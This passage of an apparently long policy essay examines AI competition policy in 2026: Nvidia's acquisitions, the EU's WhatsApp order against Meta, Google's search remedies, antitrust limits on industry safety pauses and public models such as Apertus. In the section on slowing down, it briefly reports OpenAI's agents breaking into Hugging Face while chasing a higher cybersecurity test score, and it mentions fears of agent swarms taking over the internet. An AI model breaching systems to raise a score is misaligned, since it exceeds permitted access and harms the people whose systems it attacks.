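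The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would let it "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). As of 29 October, the department had not announced a challenge to the deal or a second request, which is a detailed demand for information that delays a merger, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Nvidia needs regulators' approval and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the department still has time to act. It could sue to block the deal or accept legally binding versions of Nvidia's promises, which would protect customers only if someone checked that Nvidia kept them.

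Merger control works less well when a company can get what it wants without a merger. In 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology of Groq, a rival chip company, and hire its top executives. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia arranged the deal this way to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Whether or not the deal counts as a merger, customers have lost much of their power to bargain with Nvidia by threatening to switch to Groq. Even if the department wins, it can't easily make Groq's former executives return and compete with Nvidia.

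These questions are part of a wider investigation into Nvidia's investments, acquisitions and sales practices that began under President Biden. The investigation also covers Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD and Run:ai, which make software for managing computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Stan notes that Nvidia also faces an antitrust investigation in France. An investigation doesn't prove wrongdoing, and none of these investigations has yet given customers a new alternative.

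### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta owns WhatsApp and has built its own AI assistant into it. Its new terms for business customers kept other companies' assistants off the service, and the European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. Meta then offered to let rivals in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee too high for them to survive.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, it could be fined up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said that in fast-changing markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted" (The Irish Times, 2026, *EU orders Meta to open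 WhatsApp to rival AI agents*).

The order protects people's ability to switch assistants without leaving WhatsApp, where they talk to their friends. Meta argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, and it had a point, since ChatGPT has its own app and many users. But a small newcomer may have no other cheap way to reach people who would never download a separate app. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's argument, along with its claims that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fees gave rivals meaningful access.

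Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other very large companies now get for free what ordinary European businesses pay for. That is a fair objection to charging nothing, but a modest fee that applied equally to Meta's own assistant would address it.

Here the Commission acted about six months after opening its investigation, probably before many users had settled on Meta's assistant. Acting this quickly risks being unfair to Meta, which will have given its rivals up to three years of free access even if the Commission eventually finds that it did nothing wrong. The case also gives European governments leverage they lack over the supply of models and chips, because Meta, an American company, needs the EU's permission to do business with Europeans.

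### Google's search remedies

Google pays phone and browser makers to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department sued over this in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. ChatGPT came out while the case was pending, so Mehta's remedies order of September 2025 also covers AI products. Google may not make exclusive deals for its Gemini assistant, or require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get its app store. It must also share some search data with competitors, which can include AI companies.

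However, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let Google keep paying to be the default, though he later limited such contracts to a year. These contracts can determine which assistant people meet first on a phone or in a browser. The limit reopens that choice every year, but it doesn't help a rival that can't match Google's payments. If default status were worth $5 billion a year to Google and $2 billion to a newcomer that hasn't yet found a way to make money from its users, Google would outbid the newcomer every year.

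Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want to reverse the part of the decision that lets Google share search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states involved argue that without a ban on payments, Google remains free to use its gains from past anticompetitive conduct to buy future default placements (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The Justice Department and Google asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The two sides are still arguing in the lower court about what the order requires, and Google accuses the enforcers of going beyond it (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

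Nearly five years passed between the lawsuit and the remedy, which supports the argument in *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) that enforcement after the fact can't keep pace with technology markets. The order came too late for search engines that failed in the meantime, but in reasonable time for AI assistants. That timing was largely luck, because AI assistants happened to appear while the judge was still deciding what to do about search.

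### If the boom ends

All three cases concern an industry that is still growing. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former head of the US communications regulator, argues that after a crash, dominant AI firms could absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. He compares AI to the railways. After the financial panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into larger systems.

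Suppose an independent model maker earns $40 billion a year and owes $30 billion a year for computing. If a slump cuts its revenue by 40 per cent, to $24 billion, it can't pay its computing bill. Its cloud supplier, which earns plenty from other business, might accept ownership of the company instead of the money. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, similarly argues that Big Tech's wealth lets it take short-term losses for long-term gain. Such a purchase would be hard to stop, because American merger law allows some deals it would otherwise forbid if the company for sale is about to fail and no available buyer would harm competition less.

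Customers wouldn't necessarily lose everything in a crash. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* agrees that consolidation could follow a bust, but suggests that open-weight models might survive for others to build on. A crash might also leave plenty of cheap chips for new companies. Those chips would help newcomers only if somebody other than the largest cloud companies bought them, so a government worried about a bust could start looking for other buyers now.

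### Cheaper AI with fewer safeguards

Antitrust enforcement that restores competition also brings back its bad effects. If a government blocks the merger and the firm's AI still costs 40, a clerk whom the AI could replace earns 40. At the merged company's price of 60, she would have earned 50, because the firm could not have credibly threatened to replace her. A monopoly still protects her poorly, since technical progress could lower the price anyway. Some workers do have leverage in these deals. Nvidia needs Hugging Face's employees, so it has set aside up to $1 billion in shares for those who join it.

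Antitrust enforcement could also weaken safeguards. Like the New York garages, AI companies with more competitors might become more lenient about harms their customers don't feel. Access rules can weaken a safeguard directly, because a platform that must admit every rival assistant may struggle to exclude one that gives children dangerous advice. But companies can also invent safety concerns to keep rivals out. A regulator could let platforms exclude assistants that fail a safety standard, as long as the platform's own assistant has to pass it too.

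The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a broader objection in *Harms of AI* (2021), arguing that AI could automate too much work, push down wages and damage privacy and political debate. He attributes these harms to companies and governments developing and using AI to strengthen themselves against workers and citizens, rather than to the technology itself. Promoting competition may therefore be insufficient, and he favours regulation and policies that redirect AI research. He was writing before ChatGPT and admitted that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or large. But his reasoning fits the layoff model, in which ten competing firms replaced more workers than was best even for the firms, and adding an eleventh would not have helped.

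Supporters of antitrust can reply that regulation also depends on who has power. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that concentration gives a few companies outsized political influence, and that delay makes weak regulation, or none, more likely. If they are right, a government that wants Acemoglu's rules may need to limit the companies' power first, or the companies will help write the rules. The investigation of Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, has continued under a new president. But when Reuters asked about it, the Justice Department declined to comment and said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. A government that wants its AI companies to win may hesitate to restrain them, even if they don't lobby.

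More competitors would weaken that influence mainly where the companies disagree. Google's rivals gain from limits on Google, so they have good reason to lobby for those limits. But nearly all AI companies would be on the same side of a debate over an automation tax, and fifty of them could hire as many lobbyists as five. A government also can't rely on the companies to agree on stronger safeguards, because antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors.

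## Should rival AI companies be allowed to agree to slow down?

An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies began saying they should slow down together. An agreement could protect safeguards that competition tends to weaken, but agreeing to hold back products is also what cartels do.

### From an essay to a lawsuit

In June Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system designing and building its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. On 29 June Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such coordination.

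The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said afterwards that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare. On 28 July, staff at the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development, in case that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had signed by the next day.

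On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, he feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

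The US government was unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. But Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

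On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google. They allege that the executives' public exchange on 12 September was an illegal agreement that would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

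In October the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption from Congress and regulators. By early December, apparently, the companies had received no exemption and the court had not ruled in the lawsuit. Amodei had by then published a second essay. It proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

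### What makes an agreement illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't cover a company that acts alone, so Anthropic could stop training without breaking it. If every company stopped for its own reasons, there would still be no agreement.

An agreement doesn't have to be written down or secret. In 1939 the Supreme Court found one among eight film distributors, although nobody had shown that they negotiated with each other. A cinema manager had sent them all a letter asking them to make other cinemas charge a minimum price. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each distributor knew the others had received the same request, and they complied.

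Amodei's essay was also an open invitation, and his rivals publicly accepted it. But the distributors then did what the letter asked, whereas the AI companies' statements that the industry should slow down don't show that they slowed down. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 22 September, ten days after the essay. OpenAI did pause training that month, but because of the incident with its research model. The subscribers will probably have to show that the companies held something back because of what they had told one another.

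Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal per se, which means the court won't consider any justification. They judge most other such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well treat it as a limit on output.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be allowed to argue that their agreement made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and judges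 couldn't make an exception for an industry whose members disagreed.

AI companies could still argue that an agreement makes competition work better, for example by helping customers tell which models are reliable. But they would struggle to argue that competition itself is too dangerous, which is the main reason for wanting a slowdown. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because a disaster caused by AI would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. That would be a new exception, and a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on it.

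A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department may reply with a business review letter saying whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can give similar advisory opinions. Neither changes the law or stops state governments or customers from suing.

The risk of an antitrust suit might lead AI companies to drop even a lawful agreement to slow down, because customers who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose 50 million people subscribe to AI services and a court finds that a six-month slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less. The losses would be $300 million and the damages $900 million. Even if the companies had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they would face an expected cost of $90 million, plus years of legal fees.

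### Three kinds of cooperation

Sharing test results is the easiest kind of agreement to defend. Suppose Anthropic discovers that its new model can break into hospital computers and tells OpenAI and Google how to test for the same ability. Each company still decides what to do about its own model. Courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms, and this exchange should lead to better products. Sharing becomes riskier if the results also reveal a model's release date or price. A company that learns its rival is six months behind can relax, and its customers wait longer for something better. The companies could avoid this by sharing results through an independent laboratory that removes the commercial details.

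A common safety standard could also be lawful. The companies might agree on a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons and publish every model's score, so customers could compare them. An agreement not to sell models that fail the test would be harder to defend, because it limits what customers can buy. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, America's largest business lobby, one expert suggests that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety within existing law. Another warns that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

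In the 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring used a fire safety code to block a rival product made of plastic. The plastic product needed approval under the code, which was widely used. The steel companies packed the meeting with people recruited to vote against it, and the proposal narrowly failed. The Supreme Court later held that the companies could be liable under antitrust law. AI companies could do something similar with a rule that every maker must be able to withdraw its model after release. The rule has a real safety purpose, since nobody can recall an open-weight model, but it would also eliminate the cheapest competitors of the companies that wrote it.

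A cap on training is the hardest agreement to defend, because its whole purpose is to make companies produce less. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. They investigate and fix the problem, then resume work once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

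The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, but also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal agreement between all of them might be illegal per se. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with an auditor who runs the tests and orders the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Monitoring and penalties would make a pause more likely to last, but would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

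A cap would be difficult to set even if it were legal. Suppose the companies agreed not to increase the computing power used for training. If better algorithms cut the computing power that training needs by a factor of about 3.2 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimated for running models, then after two years the companies could do with the same computing power what would take about ten times as much today. They would have to keep lowering the cap to hold AI at the same level, and keep meeting to decide by how much.

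### An exemption, or just guidance?

An agreement to keep reviewing changes would have helped both payroll firms in the earlier example, and supporters of an exemption think AI companies are in the same position. Anthropic argued in its June essay that one company pausing alone would only change who was in front. An exemption passed by Congress could also protect the companies from lawsuits by customers and states, which a business review letter can't do.

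Such an exemption could cover only agreements about dangerous capabilities and pauses after failed tests, not prices, customers or wages. Congress could make it expire after two years and require the companies to publish what they agreed. Felstead favours some mechanism for safety cooperation, with conditions to stop companies using it to hide ordinary collusion, but not a general release from antitrust law.

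Most of the experts who replied to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One said that guidance is easier to change than a statute as the technology changes. The Chamber quotes only a handful of unnamed experts, so their replies don't show what the profession as a whole thinks. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the debate about a waiver suggests. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could use it to say which kinds of AI safety work they accept.

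Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results and for most joint standards. It would do much less for a cap on training, because the companies' biggest worry there is a lawsuit from customers, like the one filed in September, rather than from the government.

### Limits set by the government

A government could set the limits itself. If the law required every developer to stop at a certain threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The limits would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, and the people who set them would have to answer to voters, including those who don't buy AI products.

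In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed a slowdown.

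Amodei also wants government limits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compares AI models to aeroplanes, which need a regulator's approval before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, outside experts would test models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

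Ferguson's suspicion also applies to this proposal, because regulation can keep out new competitors. If testing a model cost $20 million, Anthropic would spend less than 0.2 per cent of one quarter's revenue on it, while a startup with $40 million would spend half its money. Amodei's threshold would exempt small developers, but not a newcomer trying to match the leaders.

The government also has to want the limits. Trump has rejected them, and the Defense Department spent much of 2026 trying to remove two of Anthropic's safeguards. A government that can block dangerous models might also use that power against a company that had criticised it. Amodei would restrict the power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, which seems sensible after what happened to Anthropic. For a cap on training, government limits still look better than a private agreement, because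 people outside the industry could challenge them in court or vote to change them.

### The case for no coordination

Opponents of any agreement can point out that companies don't need one to be careful. OpenAI has paused training by itself more than once. In their complaint, the subscribers accuse the companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, seems to be worried about the same disaster as Amodei. He fears that AI could kill everyone if its makers control safety through private agreements.

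Separate decisions also give customers a choice. When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, users who approved could move to Claude. If all the companies had agreed on one level of caution, users who wanted more caution would have had no provider to switch to. And if a shared standard is wrong, every company makes the same mistake.

But customers have little reason to pay for safeguards against a pandemic. So without an agreement, someone would have to make the companies pay for that kind of harm or forbid them to risk it. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an exemption, arguing that the big developers had shown they lacked the right incentives and that the government should regulate AI in advance.

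### What slowing down does for workers and governments

A slowdown would help workers mainly by giving them time. If 4 per cent of people leave an occupation each year, as Lehr and Restrepo assumed, a six-month pause would let about 2 per cent leave before better AI arrived. It would also give governments more time to set up retraining. But existing models can already do many jobs, and employers would keep using them during the pause. Workers would not be party to the agreement, so they couldn't stop the companies from ending it early.

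Governments would lose some of their power as customers if their suppliers acted together. In the earlier example, a government that could ask four suppliers separately succeeded about 59 per cent of the time, but it would succeed only 20 per cent of the time if the four decided together. Joint decisions could protect the public from a government that wants AI for mass surveillance, or prevent a government from getting help it badly needs. A joint refusal to sell would also raise separate antitrust problems, because it would be a boycott.

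### How could the public recognise a cartel?

Profits probably wouldn't reveal whether AI companies agreed to slow down out of concern for safety or to make money as a cartel, because a slowdown could raise profits either way. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on training to keep up with one another. If they all cut that spending by half and none loses customers, each saves $5 billion, whatever its motive. What they did with the money would be better evidence. Spending it on safety research would support their claim that they slowed down for safety, while raising prices for the same models would count against it.

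The public would also need to know about models that companies use but don't sell. An agreement that delayed only new releases would let the companies keep their best AI for themselves, increasing their advantage over everyone else. A limit on training would avoid this if outsiders could check it. Berkowitz reports that Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, and that Altman said OpenAI would also give them access. Those evaluators could be very useful if they were free to publish their findings, including evidence that a pause was unnecessary.

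The agreement's terms also matter. Anthropic wrote in its essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. A pause that starts when a model fails a test outsiders can repeat, and ends when the model passes, would be hard to use as a cartel. An open-ended promise to go more slowly, which is roughly what the executives made on 12 September, gives the public almost nothing to check.

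### Rivals in other countries

An American agreement wouldn't bind Chinese companies, whose best open-weight model was about three months behind by Raschka's measure. If American companies paused for six months and Chinese companies continued at full speed, the Chinese companies would be about three months ahead when the pause ended. If the Chinese companies moved at half their usual speed, perhaps because they had no new American models to learn from, they would only catch up.

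Anthropic's policy chief wants the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would mean American companies lose less ground if they pause. But Chinese developers have stayed close behind with fewer chips, and Beijing would have little reason to join a pact that seemed designed to preserve an American lead.

Even if Congress exempted a slowdown agreement between Google and OpenAI from US antitrust law, the European Union could still investigate them. The EU has its own ban on agreements that restrict competition, and it applies to foreign companies if the effects reach European customers.

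Amodei wants democratic countries to agree on safety standards first and then coordinate with authoritarian governments. A treaty between governments would avoid the Sherman Act problem, and it could cover Chinese companies as well as American ones. Each side would still need to check that the other had stopped training, and would probably have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

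## What would a publicly funded AI model change?

Antitrust cases and agreements to slow down are meant to change what private companies do. A government can also fund an AI service itself. Such a service is called a public option when people can choose between it and private ones, much as they can borrow a book from a library or buy one.

A public option could give people leverage even if most of them never use it. Customers who dislike every private provider could use it instead. If the public service publishes its costs and terms, customers could see what AI costs to run and ask why a private company charges twice as much or keeps its training data secret. Voters can also replace the politicians responsible for a public service, but they have no vote on OpenAI's board.

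### Computers, models and services

"Public AI" can mean several things. Public computing means chips that a government provides for researchers or companies to build what they like. A public model is one whose training a government paid for. A public access service runs a model and lets people use it through a website or their own software. Someone who pays for ChatGPT could switch to an access service, but would have no use for time on a public supercomputer.

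Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, sort governments' programmes into four approaches.

| Approach | What the government does | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Gets AI from private companies | The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | Dependence on those companies |
| Networked collaboration | Funds universities and institutes that largely run themselves | New York's Empire AI | Hard to match private companies' scale |
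| State-corporate fusion | Steers companies it owns or invests in | China, United Arab Emirates | Hard to tell public benefit from private gain |
| Public option | Pays for AI and runs it | Japan's ABCI computing service | Needs large, lasting public spending |

These approaches give people very different amounts of leverage. NAIRR gives American researchers computing power and models donated mainly by companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, so a researcher who is unhappy with those companies can't threaten to leave them for NAIRR.

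### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is one of the most developed public models. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. Its two sizes have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anyone can download and use it commercially. The developers also publish the training data, the code and a charter of the values they train it to follow.

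*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project received 9 million hours of chip time. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier for renting a chip, that would cost $36 million, or about seven hours of Anthropic's revenue. The figure excludes salaries and the original training, which used roughly the same amount of electricity.

People had downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times by its first anniversary, and its community lead knew of at least 70 organisations using it, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The canton of Ticino uses a version of the smaller model to translate official documents on its own systems (EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*). A Basel news site uses Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves (EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*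 (2026)).

The public can use Apertus too. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced a website where anyone can talk to the smaller model without logging in. Public AI is a nonprofit, so the website doesn't depend on the Swiss government to run it. Under a deal reported in Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026), the developers of Apertus also receive feedback that users of Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, choose to share.

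### How far behind is it?

Xu and colleagues tested the larger Apertus against other open models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off in all of them. The others included Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and EuroLLM, which European researchers built with EU funding to cover all the EU's official languages. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | EuroLLM (22B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
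|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and professional knowledge | 56.4 | 49.1 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 64.0 | 43.2 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Writing code | 70.3 | 51.6 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions | 87.8 | 71.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 69.8 | 66.3 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

The two private models have fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus, yet they beat it on every test here, including the one about Switzerland. Apertus's own developers published these results, which makes them credible. The smaller Apertus compares better with other models of its size, and follows instructions better than any of those compared.

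Some open-weight models are better than Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, and the best closed models are better still. An engineer at Artificialy, the company that adapted Apertus for Ticino, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The best open-weight models now trail by about three months.

Part of the gap comes from the developers' principles of using only openly available data and excluding websites that have asked not to be crawled, even those that asked after the data was collected. But openness can't explain all of it. The American nonprofit Ai2 also publishes the data for its OLMo 3.1, which has fewer than half as many parameters yet scored 66.0 on the knowledge test. Public money can produce better results, since K2-V2, from a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, scored 73.3.

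Apertus is weakest at the work that has made private companies rich. Xu and colleagues say they did not design its training for agents, so it is a poor substitute for Claude Code. On one test of short factual questions, the larger model answered about 60 per cent incorrectly and 23 per cent correctly.

### Public computing

American public programmes have concentrated on providing computers. New York pays for Empire AI's computing centre, but scientists at its partner universities make the technical decisions. The centre helps researchers, but a dissatisfied ChatGPT subscriber couldn't switch to it. The federal government was also developing a public model, AuroraGPT, as a research assistant, but Sitaraman and Parek described it in May 2025 as still at an early stage.

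The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, finds that most public computing programmes around the world mainly serve researchers, and warns that badly designed ones could strengthen the companies that already dominate AI. Apertus, for instance, was trained on Nvidia chips. The designers of Dawn, a British public supercomputer in Cambridge, chose Intel chips partly to avoid depending on Nvidia's software.

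The sums are small by the industry's standards. Britain's first stage of investment, which paid for Dawn and a machine in Bristol, was £500 million. That is about a thousandth of the $660 billion that forecasters expected the five largest American technology companies to invest in 2026.

### Can a weaker service discipline private companies?

A public service can lower the price of the best private one without matching its quality. In the earlier bargaining example, a firm values a closed model at 100 and pays 60 if it has no alternative, which leaves it a gain of 40. A free public service worth 35 to the firm would not affect the price, because the firm would still gain more from the closed model. If the free service were worth 50, the price would fall to 50, because at any higher price the firm would gain more by switching.

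But an open-weight model that is worth 80 to the firm and costs 25 already prevents the closed provider from charging more than 45. A public service that also costs 25 would have to be worth more than 80 to lower that price further. Apertus probably isn't worth that much to most customers, since they can download Qwen3.5 for nothing.

Apertus matters to customers who need something other models lack. AI Singapore, a national programme, adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because its researchers needed to know exactly what data the model was trained on. Artificialy often prefers it for translating between Switzerland's national languages.

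Apertus may also be good enough for simple jobs. The Swiss agency Liip, which runs a chatbot that answers questions about Zurich, compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's small model. In Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*, Luna won on 6 questions, Apertus won on 2, and they tied on 12. Twenty questions are too few to show much, and Liip had not yet used Apertus for a client. Still, a city that could switch to Apertus with little loss on most questions could credibly threaten to leave when OpenAI raises its prices.

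Public models are more valuable as insurance. If companies stopped releasing good open models, or the Chinese government stopped foreigners from downloading them, a public model that kept improving would limit how much closed providers could charge. But governments would have to keep paying for it through the years when it seemed unnecessary. Britain cut its computing programme after the 2024 election.

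A public model may also be less independent of private ones than it looks. Apertus sometimes tells users that another company made it. Xu and colleagues suspect that it learned this from text written by other companies' models. Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. A customer who switches to Apertus to avoid those biases may not escape them, though researchers can inspect its training data for the cause.

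### Lockwood's objections

In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, proposed that the US government build its own AI, from data centres to applications. Lockwood, who had worked in government supercomputing before moving into AI infrastructure, objected in *A critique of the call for public AI* that the proposal's supporters didn't understand how the industry works.

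Lockwood's main objection is that a government would have to pay AI experts more than it pays the president, and many would still leave because government work is slow and bureaucratic. Lockwood also thinks that training a rival to the best private models would be far too expensive, and asks what happens to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget. A two-week shutdown that idled the 2,048 chips used to train the larger Apertus model would waste about $2.8 million of computing time, at $4 per chip-hour.

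Switzerland's experience supports some of this. Its universities recruited people who could train a large model from scratch, so a public project can overcome the staffing problem at that level. But they had to share their supercomputer, and for about two weeks they could train Apertus only at night and at weekends because another project needed the whole machine. The larger model's training ended before it had used all the image and audio data prepared for it. Private companies also run short of chips, but they don't usually have to interrupt training for someone else's research.

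Supporters can reply that a public option doesn't need to compete at the frontier. Imanol Schlag, one of Apertus's leaders, says it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* recommends coordinating different organisations' computers, data and models instead of having one government build everything, which is close to the partnerships Lockwood favours. Taylor and Tan are more ambitious in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, where they want middle-sized countries to pool their energy, computing power, data and talent to catch up with the best models. Pooling would spread the cost, but the partners would have to agree on what to build.

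Lockwood also doubted that a major technology company would ever withhold its products from the US government over a political disagreement. Anthropic came close to doing so when it refused the Defense Department's terms, but other companies accepted them, so the department hardly needed a public model.

### Who protects users from the government?

A government that built a public model good enough to rival private ones might decide that releasing the weights was too dangerous. Xu and colleagues say that the main protection against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability, because anyone with the weights can train away its refusals. If the government instead offered the stronger model only through its own service, users would have to send their questions to the government.

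People ask chatbots about their health, their debts and their immigration status. The Vanderbilt proposal acknowledges the American government's record of spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk, and calls for strict privacy rules and independent oversight. Lockwood replies that private services need the same rules. They do, but a government, unlike a company, can arrest the people whose data it holds. When a model is safe to release, people are better protected if they can run it themselves or through a host they trust, as they can with Apertus.

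A capable public model would also give the government more power over everyone else. A government that owned one wouldn't need a private supplier to agree to its demands. The two limits Anthropic defended, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, would then depend entirely on the law and on officials' willingness to refuse orders.

Governments can reduce this danger by making the developers independent of politicians. Universities run Apertus, for example, and their published charter lets outsiders check which values they are training into it. An organisation that disagrees with one of those values can retrain its own copy. But making a public model independent of elected politicians also gives voters less direct control over it, because they can't vote out the professors who wrote the charter.

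### What Americans say they want

Supporters of public AI often cite a September 2023 survey in which 73 per cent of Americans backed a public option. The question was about a publicly run cloud computing system that would compete with those of the big technology companies, not about a public chatbot (Economic Security Project's *New Poll* (2023)).

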